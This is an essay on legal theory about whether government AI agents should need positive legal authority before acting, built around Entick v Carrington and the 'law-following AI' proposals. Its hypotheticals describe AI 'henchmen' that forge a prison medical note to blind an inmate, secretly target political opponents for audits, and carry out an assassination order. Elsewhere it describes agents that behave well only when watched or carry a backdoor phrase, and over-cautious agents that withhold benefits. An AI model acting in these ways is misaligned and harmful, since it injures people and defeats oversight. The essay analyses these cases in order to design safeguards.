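# Legal authority for the state, liberty for private parties: should government AI agents face stricter rules?

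## Public authority and private liberty in law

In many legal systems, a public body needs legal authority for what it does, while a private person may do anything the law does not forbid. Lawyers developed this distinction for ministers, constables and tax officials. Governments now plan to give some of these officials' work to AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a person or organisation), and it is unclear whether the distinction should apply to them.

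*Entick v Carrington & Ors*, decided by the Court of Common Pleas in 1765, is a standard English authority for the rule that the state needs legal authority to act. John Entick wrote for *The Monitor*, a weekly paper that attacked the government. On 6 November 1762 the Earl of Halifax, a secretary of state, signed a warrant ordering four royal messengers, including Nathan Carrington, to find Entick and bring him in with his books and papers. Five days later they entered his house through an open outer door and stayed for four hours. They searched several rooms and pieces of furniture, read what they chose, and took Entick away with some of his papers. He sued them for trespass. The jury assessed his damages at £300 and left the judges to decide whether the messengers had acted unlawfully.

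The messengers had two defences. The first was a 1750 statute that protected constables and other officers who carried out a magistrate's warrant, but the judges held that it did not cover a secretary of state or his messengers. The second was that the warrant itself was lawful. For this the defendants relied mainly on past practice, as secretaries of state had issued such warrants without challenge since the Revolution of 1688. Their counsel also argued by analogy that a secretary of state could order a search because he could commit a man to prison for treason, and that warrants should be allowed for libels because magistrates could issue them for stolen goods.

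The judges in Entick's case reasoned that anyone who enters a neighbour's land without permission is a trespasser, even if he does no damage, and "must justify it by law". The messengers therefore had to show a law that authorised their entry, and the judges could find none. They held that a practice that began with the Revolution was "too modern to be law". They answered the argument that the public gains when officials seize a libel before it appears in print by saying that the legislature could make such seizures lawful if it agreed. The messengers' orders did not protect them either, because a warrant protects nobody who executes it if its author has no power to issue it.

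It is harder to say how general a rule the judges laid down, because there was no official report of what Lord Camden, the chief justice, said from the bench. The short report quoted so far is by George Wilson, who published it in 1770. Francis Hargrave printed a longer one, *Entick v. Carrington*, in 1781. In it, Camden says that a power over treason does not imply a power over lesser offences, because special authorities are "always strictly confined to the letter". The best-known line in the case, "If it is law, it will be found in our books", also comes from Hargrave's version. Lincoln's Inn notes in its account of the case that lawyers have used that line to argue that government may act only as the law expressly allows.

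Camden may never have said the famous line. Arvind and Burset (2022), in *A New Report of Entick v. Carrington (1765)*, published a manuscript based on notes that the barrister Edward Moore took in court, and they give good reasons to trust it over Hargrave's text, whose origin is obscure. The line does not appear in the manuscript. There, Camden held that a power so extensive "ought to be as clear as it is extensive", and that the law books did not show this one. On this version, the need for authority rises with the size of the power an official claims, and a modest act might need little. Hargrave did not invent the idea entirely, because Wilson's report has a sentence about what "our books" would contain, but that sentence concerns this particular power and not powers in general.

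Trespass was a wrong whoever committed it, so a private person who had searched Entick's desk without his consent would also have been liable. The case therefore establishes that office, orders and long habit do not excuse an official from the ordinary law, but it does not by itself show that officials need permission for things that everyone else may freely do.

### When the law is silent

Craig (2020) writes in *Legality* that all legal systems require the administration to point to some lawful ground for its action. In the United Kingdom that ground may be a statute, the common law or the prerogative, meaning the powers the Crown holds without any statute. In the European Union it may be a treaty article, a regulation, a directive or a decision. If a British public body can name no such ground, its action is invalid, and a challenger needs no further argument.

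In this report, the legality principle is the rule that a public body may act only where the law gives it authority, and only within the limits of that authority. Those limits matter even when the body has the relevant power. Craig discusses the lawyers' stock example of a teacher whose employer dismisses her for the colour of her hair. The employer has a power to dismiss, but a court may hold that hair colour is irrelevant to the purposes for which Parliament gave that power, and that the dismissal falls outside it.

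A private person has residual liberty, the freedom to do anything the law does not forbid. In most situations the two rules give the same answer. If a statute prohibits an act, neither an official nor a private citizen may do it, and if a statute permits both of them to do it, both may. They come apart when no rule mentions the act at all. Suppose that no statute and no decided case has anything to do with compiling a list of the people who attended a public meeting. A curious neighbour may compile one, since nothing forbids it. A police force that wants the same list must, under the legality principle, name the rule that allows it to make one, and if there is no such rule it must do without the list. (Lawyers dispute how much of the everyday activity of government the principle reaches, but that is how it operates where it applies.)

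### Two demands in "obey the law"

An instruction to obey the law can therefore mean either "do nothing that the law forbids" or "do nothing without legal authority". German administrative lawyers call the first demand the priority of law (*Vorrang des Gesetzes*) and the second the reservation of law (*Vorbehalt des Gesetzes*). The Hanns Seidel Foundation's *Principle of Legality of Administrative Action*, a lesson from a training course in administrative law, states that no administrative act may contradict a legal provision and that acts of intervention are permissible only if they rest on one. It thus applies the second demand only to acts of intervention, a limit that Craig's formulation does not have.

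In English, "the principle of legality" often covers both demands, but the publisher of Rieckhoff's *Der Vorbehalt des Gesetzes im Europarecht* uses it to translate the German term for the second alone, the demand that a statute authorise state intrusions. Rieckhoff examines the reasons for this demand and finds that European law already rests it firmly on the rule of law, while democracy and basic rights have only begun to gain ground as foundations. These reasons bear on whether the demand should extend to machines. If a statute is required so that elected representatives consent to an intrusion before it happens, it makes little difference whether a clerk or a computer carries it out.

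The two demands also call for different checks. To satisfy the priority of law, one looks for a rule that prohibits the proposed act and goes ahead if there is none. To satisfy the reservation of law, one looks for a rule that permits the act, confirms that the act stays within that rule, and stops if no such rule can be found. Overlooking a prohibition leads to an unlawful act, whereas overlooking a permission leads to the refusal of a lawful one. In a benefits office, such a refusal may mean that a family goes without money the law entitles it to.

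### Liberties and powers

Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American jurist of the early twentieth century, distinguished liberties from powers. A person has a liberty to do something when she has no duty not to do it. Someone who walks in a public park has a liberty to do so because she owes nobody a duty to stay out, and her walk doesn't change anyone else's rights or duties. A power is the ability to change a legal position, whether one's own or somebody else's. A tax authority that issues a valid demand exercises a power over the recipient, who then has a new duty to pay by a certain date.

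When the law is silent, a person has a liberty but not a power. A tax demand has no legal effect unless a rule makes it binding, even if the sender was free to send it. Diver explains in *Legal Powers* that a power has to come from a legal rule, which also sets the conditions for its use: who may exercise it, in what circumstances, by what procedure and in respect of whom. If someone purports to use a power without meeting those conditions, the result is either void from the start or a court can cancel it. The decision in *Entick* rested partly on such a condition. The warrant told the messengers to bring Entick and his papers before Halifax, but they brought them before Halifax's law clerk. The judges thought this was also wrong, because a secretary of state had to do this part of his job in person.

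Private people also depend on rules that give their acts legal effect. Diver's examples include contracts of sale, marriages and the creation of companies, none of which would be possible if the law did not provide for them. So residual liberty does not remove every need for legal authority. A car buyer exercising a legal power needs a rule that gives the act its effect, just as a tax inspector does. Public and private actors differ in their liberties, which cover acts that change nobody's legal position and that any private person may do without permission, such as looking, asking questions, keeping notes and writing letters. Much of what an AI agent does at a computer is of this kind, including opening web pages, comparing records, compiling a file on someone and drafting a message. A private user's agent may do these things if no law prohibits them, but if the legality principle applies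 to such acts, a government's agent also needs legal authority for them.

### Law-following agents and henchmen

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as AI systems that can perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. It uses this demanding definition because it is about the systems that AI companies hope to build, but it adds that a less demanding one would probably serve law and policy better. For questions of authority, it matters that the system acts on behalf of a person or body, called its principal. Its level of skill hardly matters, because an unskilled agent can send out an unlawful tax demand as easily as an expert one.

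O'Keefe and colleagues define a law-following AI as an agent that is loyal to its principal only within the bounds of the law. Its designers build it to refuse illegal orders, and to refuse illegal means to a lawful end, even when its user wants them. An AI henchman is also loyal, but nothing in its design obliges it to obey the law. Older proposals for law-abiding machines mostly relied on programmers to translate a few fixed rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues instead expect agents to read statutes and cases in ordinary language, reason about them and consult lawyers on hard questions.

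Halifax's warrant is a fair test of these definitions. A henchman would have executed it, while a law-following agent would have had to ask whether a secretary of state could issue such a warrant at all. That was not an easy question in November 1762. Decades of unchallenged practice suggested that he could, and the court that held otherwise did not rule until 1765, after hearing two rounds of argument. Carrington, who by Arvind and Burset's account had been a messenger for nearly thirty-five years, carried out the warrant.

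The definition also leaves open which of the two demands a law-following AI must meet. O'Keefe and colleagues write mostly about refusing illegal actions, which sounds like the priority of law. One could answer that a public body acts illegally when it acts without authority, so an agent that follows all of the law would also respect the reservation of law. But that depends on which laws its designers tell it to follow. The article proposes a broad set, with core parts of constitutional and criminal law as examples. An agent told to follow only criminal law would have no reason to refrain from an act that was not a crime, even if it could find no authority for it.

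American constitutional law adds a second difference between public and private, the state-action doctrine. Under this doctrine, most constitutional rights restrain only the government and those whose conduct counts as the government's. A police officer who searches a home without good reason may violate the Fourth Amendment, while a burglar who does the same violates only ordinary law. When a private company works for the state, courts have several tests for deciding whether its conduct counts as the government's.

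People disagree about whether these two differences, the legality principle and the limited reach of constitutional rights, justify stricter law-following requirements for government AI agents than for private ones. Some think they do, and that government agents especially should reliably refuse illegal orders, because the state is so powerful and because immunity from suits and prosecutions often leaves the state's victims without a remedy. A more demanding position would build the reservation of law into the agent, so that it acts only when it can identify positive authority, meaning a legal rule that permits the public body to take the action. Others reject both positions and think the rules should not depend on the line between state and citizen, because a rich company or individual with AI henchmen could also threaten life and liberty and should face the same duties.

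## The case for stricter duties on government AI agents

The most developed case for stricter duties comes from O'Keefe and colleagues, legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI, Yale and Cambridge. They argue that before a government gives an AI agent a role in which lawless behaviour could threaten life or liberty, it should have to show that the agent follows the law. They take no firm position on whether private users should have to do the same. Three arguments support stricter rules for government agents: officials act legitimately only within the powers the law gives them, the state has unusual power to coerce people, and people wronged by the state often cannot get a remedy. The arguments rest on different facts, and only the first depends on the legality principle.

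### Legitimacy and the "bad man"

According to O'Keefe and colleagues, a basic premise of American constitutionalism, and of the rule of law more generally, is that officials act legitimately only when they use powers that the people granted them through law and respect the limits on those powers. They cite Alexander Hamilton's statement in *The Federalist* that an act of a delegated authority is void if it goes against the authority's commission. An AI agent that issues a subpoena uses the same delegated power as the official it replaces, so the same conditions should presumably apply.

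The article compares an AI henchman, which ignores those conditions, to the "bad man" described by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court. Holmes wrote in 1897 that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else should look at it as a bad man does, caring only about the consequences of breaking it. An AI henchman obeys a rule only when its principal would lose more from getting caught than he would gain from the offence. The article contrasts this with what the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, in which a person accepts a rule as a guide to her own conduct and as a standard for judging other people's. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI system can have this attitude, claiming only that designers can make it behave as if it did.

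Many private people sometimes treat legal penalties as a price, and the law mostly tolerates this. A courier company, for example, may park illegally every day and count the fines as a business cost. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that public servants may not treat legal sanctions this way. They point out that the preferred remedy for a constitutional violation is an injunction, which orders the government to stop, and that the law protects government employees who refuse illegal orders. Halifax could not have made the search of Entick's house legitimate by paying him the £300 in advance.

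### Coercive power

O'Keefe and colleagues list powers that a government might give AI agents: starting prosecutions, issuing subpoenas, reading tax records and intelligence files, breaking into protected computers, deciding who gets benefits, steering military drones and giving orders to soldiers. Few private users could lawfully do many of these things. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine AI investigators that apply for a warrant, collect evidence by hacking into the suspect's devices, and pass it to AI prosecutors, which draft the charges for human lawyers to approve. Some abuses would be hard to detect. A tax agency's AI agents could single out the government's political opponents for audits without leaving any record of the decision, and a taxpayer who suspected this would have little evidence to show a court.

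The largest abuses of state power have needed many people's help. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator depends on soldiers, police officers and civil servants, some of whom may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that loyal AI agents would remove this obstacle. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president in a difficult re-election campaign secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to assassinate her rival. They adapted it from Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States* (2024). The majority held that a president is immune from prosecution for acts within his exclusive constitutional powers, and lawyers disagree about whether this immunity would cover such an order. Human commandos would still have a legal duty to refuse the order and could be prosecuted for carrying it out, but no comparable threat would restrain an AI agent.

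Human staff are an imperfect safeguard, as Carrington's obedience to Halifax shows, and an invented scenario is not evidence of how soldiers or machines would behave. But the argument assumes only that somebody in a large organisation will usually balk at a grossly illegal order, whereas nobody in a workforce of henchmen would.

### The AI warden

American law already makes it hard to recover damages for official wrongdoing. O'Keefe and colleagues use an example to show how AI agents could make it harder still. A prisoner must take medicine daily for a month or suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. He says something disrespectful to a guard, and the warden, wanting to make an example of him, forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The prisoner calls his lawyer to get an emergency court order, but she cannot call back until the next day, and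 he permanently loses some of his sight.

Suppose the warden is human. The prisoner cannot sue the state, because the example assumes a state with very strong sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue a state without its consent. But he can sue the warden under section 1983, a federal statute that allows claims for damages against any "person" who uses state authority to violate federal rights. Officials often defeat such claims through qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that the law had already clearly established. That defence would probably fail here, because the Supreme Court made clear in *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976) that prison staff violate the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments if they intentionally interfere with prescribed treatment. The warden may not have much money, but American states usually indemnify their officials,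 so the state would probably pay any damages even though the prisoner cannot sue it.

Now suppose the warden is an AI agent that runs the prison by sending orders to the staff. Its instructions might be lawful, such as to reduce insubordination, but a henchman would use illegal means if they worked, and it sends the pharmacist the same forged note. The state is still immune under its own law, and section 1983 does not allow damages claims against states. The claim against the warden now fails too, because an AI agent is not a "person" under section 1983 or any other law. With no liable warden, the state has nothing to indemnify. The medical staff believed a forged note, and an innocent mistake like that does not ordinarily support a section 1983 claim. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the prisoner has no remedy, and that the only reason is that a machine replaced a human official.

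That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the prisoner could also try to sue the official who installed the agent or the company that built it. The official would probably not be liable unless she knew what the agent was likely to do. The company seems a better defendant, since O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that developers might be liable for negligence or defective products. But the prisoner would then have to win a case about how the company designed its software, when his complaint is that a prison punished him by withholding medicine.

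Criminal law has a similar gap. Federal law makes it a crime for an official to wilfully deprive someone of constitutional rights, and the most serious cases can carry the death penalty. The human warden would have had reason to fear prosecution even if he expected the state to pay any damages. An AI agent in his place would not face that threat and would have to consider only the consequences for its principal.

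Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, adds further reasons why remedies against government are weak. Damages come out of public funds, so senior officials have little financial reason to prevent wrongs by their subordinates. Criminals in government may hope for a pardon, and the state can usually spend more on a lawsuit than its opponent. Many American states have even abolished the old right to resist an unlawful arrest. Participants disagreed about how well liability would work against private users, but few of them disputed that it would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. (The Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe directs research, hosted the meeting, so that agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from a less sympathetic group.)

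### If the state had no immunity

Legislatures can change rules on immunity, and O'Keefe and colleagues themselves suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm done by its AI henchmen. If every legislature went further and made it as easy to sue the state for its agents' wrongs as to sue a company, the prisoner would get his damages, and requiring anyone to test the agent before using it might seem unnecessary.

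Much of the case for stricter duties would hold even if people could sue the government for damages. Money would not restore the prisoner's sight. The taxpayer would still have to discover why the agency had chosen him for an audit, and then prove it. After a successful coup, there might be no independent court left to hear a claim against the new ruler. Damages would still come from public funds, so the officials who chose the agent might hardly notice them. And if officials may not treat damages as the price of breaking the law, a government that breaks the law and pays promptly has still acted illegitimately.

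Several of these reasons also apply to private users. A company's agent can do permanent harm and conceal the evidence, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that companies can arrange their affairs so that they have no money to pay a judgment. Immunity therefore matters more to the case for treating government agents differently than to the general case for law-following agents. In a country where people can easily sue the state, the difference would have to rest mainly on legitimacy and coercive power.

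Only the argument from legitimacy relies on the legality principle, and only for its claim that officials need a grant of power. Its other claim, that they must not do what the law forbids, applies to private people too. The arguments from coercion and immunity have little to do with the principle. Someone who thought that officials had as much residual liberty as everybody else could still worry about an agent with the power to jail people. Immunity is a privilege of the state, and one can want safeguards to make up for it without believing that every official act needs a legal basis.

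The argument from legitimacy also supports more than O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose. If every official act needs a grant of power, so does designing a leaflet for a national park, yet they use park information as an example of work that may not require a law-following agent. The argument would also suggest that agents should look for a grant of power before they act, whereas the first laws O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want agents to follow are a core set of prohibitions. The scope of their proposal fits the argument from coercion much more closely.

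### What private users would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues expect more from after-the-fact remedies when the user is a private party than when it is the government. Courts could, for example, treat the use of an AI henchman as negligent in itself, or hold a principal liable for the agent's wrongs roughly as employers are for their employees'. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think police and civil courts can probably provide a significant check even if some private users have henchmen.

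According to Lawfare's *Proceedings*, participants at the Cambridge workshop disagreed about whether liability modeled on that of employers or corporations would give companies adequate incentives. Those who doubted it pointed to insurance. A company insured against claims will behave more safely only if its insurer can price the risk accurately or get the company to reduce it. Cybersecurity insurers have had the same opportunity, and they do not seem to have improved their customers' security practices much.

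The alternative is prior approval. Private developers would have to prove to a regulator, perhaps one modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, that their agents were safe before releasing them. O'Keefe and colleagues see an obvious reason to require this, which is that the state has an interest in obedience to its most fundamental laws. They also see a possible benefit to privacy, because the police would have less reason to watch people whose agents reliably obeyed the law. But they worry that a badly designed approval system could seriously damage innovation and personal liberty, and that strict limits on who may possess powerful agents could create dangers of their own. One of the lighter options they mention is to require developers to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so. They are undecided, and say that rules for private users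 are less urgent than rules for government.

Approval rules may also favour incumbent firms, as Lawfare's *Proceedings* notes, and so concentrate power in a few companies. It adds that this worry has less force for a rule about government agents. That seems right, since a start-up that could not afford the test could still sell to non-government customers. But agencies may buy their agents from private companies, and an expensive test would give the largest contractors an advantage in that market.

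The US government has so far not required private developers to get prior approval. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release, and the law firm Spencer Fane points out that the order explicitly disclaims any mandatory licensing requirement.

### Is perfect obedience desirable?

Even people who approve of a law may not want machines to apply it without exception. Officials sometimes adopt a broader rule than they expect to enforce, because a broad rule is easier to write and administer. Some disobedience may also be necessary for the law to develop. O'Keefe and colleagues accept both points and do not ask for perfect obedience to every law.

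Lawfare's *Proceedings* compares an agent that complies automatically with a state that enforces automatically, and people tend to resent automatic enforcement. One of its examples is a speed camera that Zurich scrapped after it had issued millions in fines. Another is European data-protection law. If software monitored every website for breaches, rules that hardly anyone enforces would suddenly matter a great deal, even where legislators never intended them to be applied so aggressively.

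Only a private person can object to all this as a loss of liberty, because under the legality principle a public body has no residual liberty. A police force, for example, has no claim to any freedom to search houses unlawfully. A government also doesn't need to break a rule to change it, since it can ask the legislature, as the judges in *Entick* pointed out. The speed camera is an example of the state enforcing the law against drivers, which is different from the state obeying the law itself. A driver in Zurich could want fewer automatic fines and still want the police to follow every rule about where they may put a camera.

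The objection is stronger where the law is uncertain. An agent that refused every act with some risk of illegality would refuse many lawful acts that people depend on. Lawfare's *Proceedings* mentions an autonomous weapon that applies the laws of war too cautiously, refuses to engage a lawful target, and endangers the soldiers who rely on it. The state loses no liberty, but the soldiers are worse off, as is a family whose benefits an over-cautious agent withholds. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents run some legal risk, though they do not say how much. There is a good case for allowing less risk when an agent is about to search or punish someone than when it is about to pay them.

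### Funding that depends on a test

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to fund federal agencies' purchase and use of AI agents only on the condition that the agents are law-following. The statute would define "law-following" and specify a method for demonstrating it, and an agency could deploy an agent only after using that method to show that it met the definition. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan feel most strongly about the government's most coercive domestic work, such as surveillance, investigation, prosecution, law enforcement and incarceration. Elsewhere, they want to leave agencies some freedom to experiment.

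O'Keefe and colleagues describe the test as an evaluation with a minimum score, and they compare it to existing rules about who may work for the government. Convicted felons, for instance, generally cannot join the FBI or the armed forces and usually cannot get a security clearance. The comparison is a good one, since these rules also exclude people because of what they might do in the job. As back-up measures, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could set aside regulatory orders that came from an AI henchman, and that Congress could require agencies to run agents only on chips that would not support uncertified agents.

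A funding condition also avoids a dispute about whether machines can have legal duties. Under current law, only persons have such duties, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose a new category of "legal actor", which would have duties but not necessarily rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines this idea critically, and Lawfare's *Proceedings* records two objections to it. Some participants feared that it would draw attention away from the companies that build the agents. Others thought that nobody could fairly decide whether an agent had broken a duty without giving it some rights, such as a right to counsel or to appeal. Under a funding condition, the duty can fall on the agency, which must show that its agent refuses to take actions that would be illegal for a human official.

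The proposal alone would not have protected the prisoner who lost his sight, because he was in a state prison and Congress funds the federal government's agents. A similar condition would cover that prison only if the state's legislature adopted one or Congress attached one to money it gives the states.

The test would have to detect agents that behave well only while someone is watching, and agents with a "backdoor", such as a secret phrase that turns off the law-following behaviour. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise both problems for AI agents in general. The problems are worse in government, because the officials who arrange the test may themselves want a backdoor. If each agency could write and mark its own test, the condition would be worth very little. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also leave open whether such a law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive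 branch.

In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, drafted a standard clause for AI contracts. Under its *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, the government could use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system, with some qualification, "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the contractor's discretionary policies. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), reads this as a restriction on guardrails that go "beyond what applicable law requires".

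It is less clear how the clause would apply to a vendor that trained its agent to refuse illegal orders when no statute required this. The vendor could argue that an illegal order falls outside a licence for lawful purposes. An official who believed his order was lawful might reply that the refusal was only the vendor's policy. Under the funding proposal, by contrast, an agency could deploy the agent in a coercive role only if the agent would refuse illegal orders. GSA later postponed the new terms and extended the comment period to 3 April 2026, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. In July the Congressional Research Service still knew of no federal guidance specific to AI agents, according to Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance*.

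### Companies and the cost of delay

It may seem odd to require a prison but not a bank to show that its AI agents will follow the law, because the law already tries to make companies lawful by design. O'Keefe and colleagues give several examples. Delaware lets people incorporate only for a "lawful business or purposes", and courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law. Directors breach their duty of good faith if they intentionally cause the company to act illegally, and they must also watch for violations by others who act for it. O'Keefe and colleagues say these rules support designing AI agents in the same way and requiring an agent's principal to demonstrate that the agent will follow the law, and their reasoning applies to private principals as well as to government.

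Company founders, however, do not have to prove that their company will obey the law before they set it up, and dissolution is an extreme measure that follows repeated illegality. The analogy therefore supports a duty to make private agents law-following, with penalties for failing to do so, but gives much less support to testing every private agent in advance. The Delaware statute also lets a company pursue any lawful business, which is residual liberty in statutory form and more freedom than the legality principle allows a public body.

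A test might also slow government adoption of AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal, and they themselves want governments to adopt agents, for several reasons. Agents could make public services faster and more reliable. Foreign governments may adopt them without hesitation. The state may also need trusted AI systems to supervise private ones, because people may be unable to judge what very capable systems are doing without such help. O'Keefe and colleagues use these points to argue against the simpler policy of banning government use of AI agents, and they present law-following design as a way to get most of the benefits with fewer of the dangers. They are optimistic that a test can allow rapid adoption, but concede that someone still has to work out how.

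Restricting the test to coercive roles would limit the burden on agencies. Until an agent passes, human investigators and wardens can keep doing the work under their existing legal duties, and the agency can use other agents for its leaflets. But O'Keefe and colleagues expect some criminals to use AI henchmen, and a police force with only human investigators might then struggle to keep up. Still, constitutional law often accepts some delay to prevent abuse. For example, police officers who must get a warrant lose time even when the search is fully justified. How much delay a law-following test would cause depends on its design, which O'Keefe and colleagues leave to future research.

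## The case for acting only on positive legal authority

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to fund a test of whether a government AI agent refuses to act illegally. A more demanding test would also check whether the agent can name the legal rule that permits its next action, and whether it stops if it can't find one. An agent that looks only for prohibitions treats every gap in the law as permission, and new technology creates many gaps because legislators rarely forbid things that nobody has yet been able to do.

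Nobody seems to have proposed the more demanding test outright for AI agents. It extends public-law doctrine, mainly the legality principle and the rules about who may exercise an official's power. O'Keefe and colleagues come close to it when they quote a passage from *The Federalist* in which Hamilton dismisses the idea that officials may do "not only what their powers do not authorize, but what they forbid". He treats acting without authority and acting against a prohibition as separate wrongs.

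### Legal protection by design

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, has done much of the groundwork for a stricter view. In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, she connects the protection people get from law with the fact that modern law is written text. Readers can disagree about what a text means, so an official applying it has to choose an interpretation, and the person affected can argue for a different one in court. Software that applies a rule automatically can remove that opportunity. Her remedy, which she calls legal protection by design, is to build comparable protections into the technology.

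Hildebrandt's chapter is part of COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation that cites the record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act as a typical example of legal protection by design. The project also set out to develop a requirement of "effective testability" for automated legal judgments, as a new way to ensure that people can contest decisions about them. Having agents record the rules they rely on would serve this aim well. If a tax agency's agent chose someone for an audit, that person could look up the rule and argue that it did not apply. But people can contest decisions even if an agent doesn't need a legal basis before every act, so the stricter test goes further than Hildebrandt does.

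Her colleague Diver warns that the private designer of a system may end up deciding what its users have the power to do, without the constraints that bind a legislature. Suppose a benefits office buys software with a button marked "suspend payment". The button makes it easy to suspend payments but gives the office no new legal power to do so.

*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) offers a working definition of legality for public authorities that automate their decisions. It requires considering the powers that the law grants to the authority, how the law designs those powers, the procedure for using them, and whether the authority may hand public tasks to private entities. This definition could nearly serve as a checklist for a government AI agent.

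Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) come closest to an actual design in *Law at the Speed of AI*, which promotes their own architecture. A department using it would register each agent with a mandate recording which officer holds the statutory power and how much of it the agent may use. Software would check each proposed act against the mandate and the law in force at that moment. If the statute reserved the act for the officer, the software would send it to her before the agent did anything.

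Blycha and colleagues also point out that existing technical protocols can show that an agent has permission to use a computer system, but not that anyone had the legal authority to grant that permission. A police agent with a valid password can open a database whether or not the force may lawfully search it. The mandate Blycha and colleagues propose would help, but it depends on the legal advice behind it. If a department misreads its statute, the software will apply the misreading in every case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an unlawful method to raise welfare debts automatically, shows how many people this can affect. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation of their architecture as an open question.

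### The two decision rules

The rule for a private user's agent is short: it may act if no prohibition applies. A public body's agent may act only if all of these conditions hold:

- A valid legal rule covers the act.
- The facts satisfy the rule's conditions, and the act serves the rule's purpose.
- This public body holds the power, and the law allows it to exercise the power through this agent.
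- No prohibition applies.

Halifax's messengers would have failed at the start, because no rule covered the search of Entick's house. Even if a statute had allowed magistrates to order such searches, the messengers would have failed, because Halifax was a secretary of state, who did not count as a magistrate for that purpose.

The requirement about purpose will often be the hardest to apply. Craig observes that the result of a case can depend on how broadly the court describes the purpose of a power. Statutes often don't list everything an official may take into account, so there may be no obviously correct description. For example, a power to collect information "for policing" probably covers a list of the people who attended a political meeting if its purpose is to keep the police well informed, but the list is much harder to justify if the purpose is to prevent and detect crime. An agent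 could therefore find the right statute and still be unsure whether it had authority.

Authority in this sense differs from the permission a principal gives an agent. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that under the common law an agent must follow lawful instructions and act only within the scope of the authority its principal has granted. This limit applies to private agents too. A travel agent asked to buy a train ticket may not buy the client a car. A police force's agent also needs the force's permission, but the force cannot permit anything that it has no power to do itself. Carrington had his principal's written permission, and the court still held that he was a trespasser.

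An agent would not have to search for legal authority before every action. A clerk who processes pension claims seldom thinks about her legal authority, because the department's lawyers settled the question when they designed her job. They could do the same for an agent by approving routine types of task in advance and recording the legal basis for each. The agent would then need to search only when a request fell outside the approved types. It would still need a rule for acts that may not require any authority, a question on which the English decisions in *Malone* and *Fewings* support different answers.

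### Profiling people at a meeting

Suppose a user asks an agent to profile the people who attended a lawful public meeting by buying location data from a broker, picking out the phones that were in the hall, and finding out who owns them. The agent estimates a 10% chance that some law prohibits the task and a 40% chance that some law gives a public body positive authority for it (both figures are invented). One can read these estimates as predictions of what a court would decide. Lawfare's *Proceedings* discusses designing law-following agents to judge legality in this way.

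Suppose the agent's user is either a private political consultancy or a police force, and its designers can choose between two thresholds. Under a prohibition threshold, the agent refuses to act if there is more than a 20% chance that the law prohibits the action. Under an authority threshold, it acts only if there is at least an 80% chance that the law authorizes the action.

| User | Refuse above a 20% chance of prohibition | Require at least an 80% chance of authority |
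|---|---|---|
| Political consultancy | Acts | Refuses, although it needs no authority |
| Police force | Acts, although it probably lacks authority | Refuses |

Under the prohibition threshold, both agents go ahead. That works well for the consultancy, which has a 90% chance of acting lawfully, but badly for the police, whose agent estimates a 60% chance that the force has no authority. If the legality principle applies to such profiling, the police act lawfully only if they have authority and no law prohibits the task. The chance of that is 36% if the two uncertainties are independent (0.4 × 0.9), and between 30% and 40% however they are related.

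Both thresholds require the same level of confidence. An agent that refuses above a 20% chance of prohibition has to be at least 80% sure that nothing prohibits the task, and an agent with the authority threshold has to be 80% sure that something permits it. The police agent with the authority threshold therefore stops because it has to be sure of permission rather than the absence of a prohibition. Making an agent more careful about prohibitions would not have the same effect, because the prohibition threshold would have to fall below 10% to stop the police, and that would stop the consultancy too.

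For simplicity, the example gives both users the same 10% chance of prohibition. In the United States, that chance would probably be higher for the police, because constitutional rights restrain them but usually not a consultancy. The stricter rule matters most where those rights do not apply, or where courts have not yet decided how they apply to a new kind of data.

A refusal need not be final. The agent could tell the force's lawyer that it had found no clear authority, and the lawyer might know of a statute the agent had missed. If no such statute existed, the force could ask the legislature for the power. The government would then have to ask for a power before using it. An agent that looked only for prohibitions would instead leave the people at the meeting to discover the profile and complain.

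### Choosing the threshold

The figure of 80% is arbitrary, but there is a way to think about where to set it. Let *p* be the chance that an act is lawful, *U* the harm of carrying it out if it is unlawful, and *R* the harm of refusing it if it is lawful. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*U*, and refusing has an expected harm of *pR*. Acting is better when

*p* > *U* / (*U* + *R*).

A threshold of 80% therefore implies that an unlawful act is four times as bad as a mistaken refusal. That ratio may be too low for a police profile of political opponents. For a benefit payment, a mistaken refusal may be as bad as a mistaken payment, which would put the threshold at 50%.

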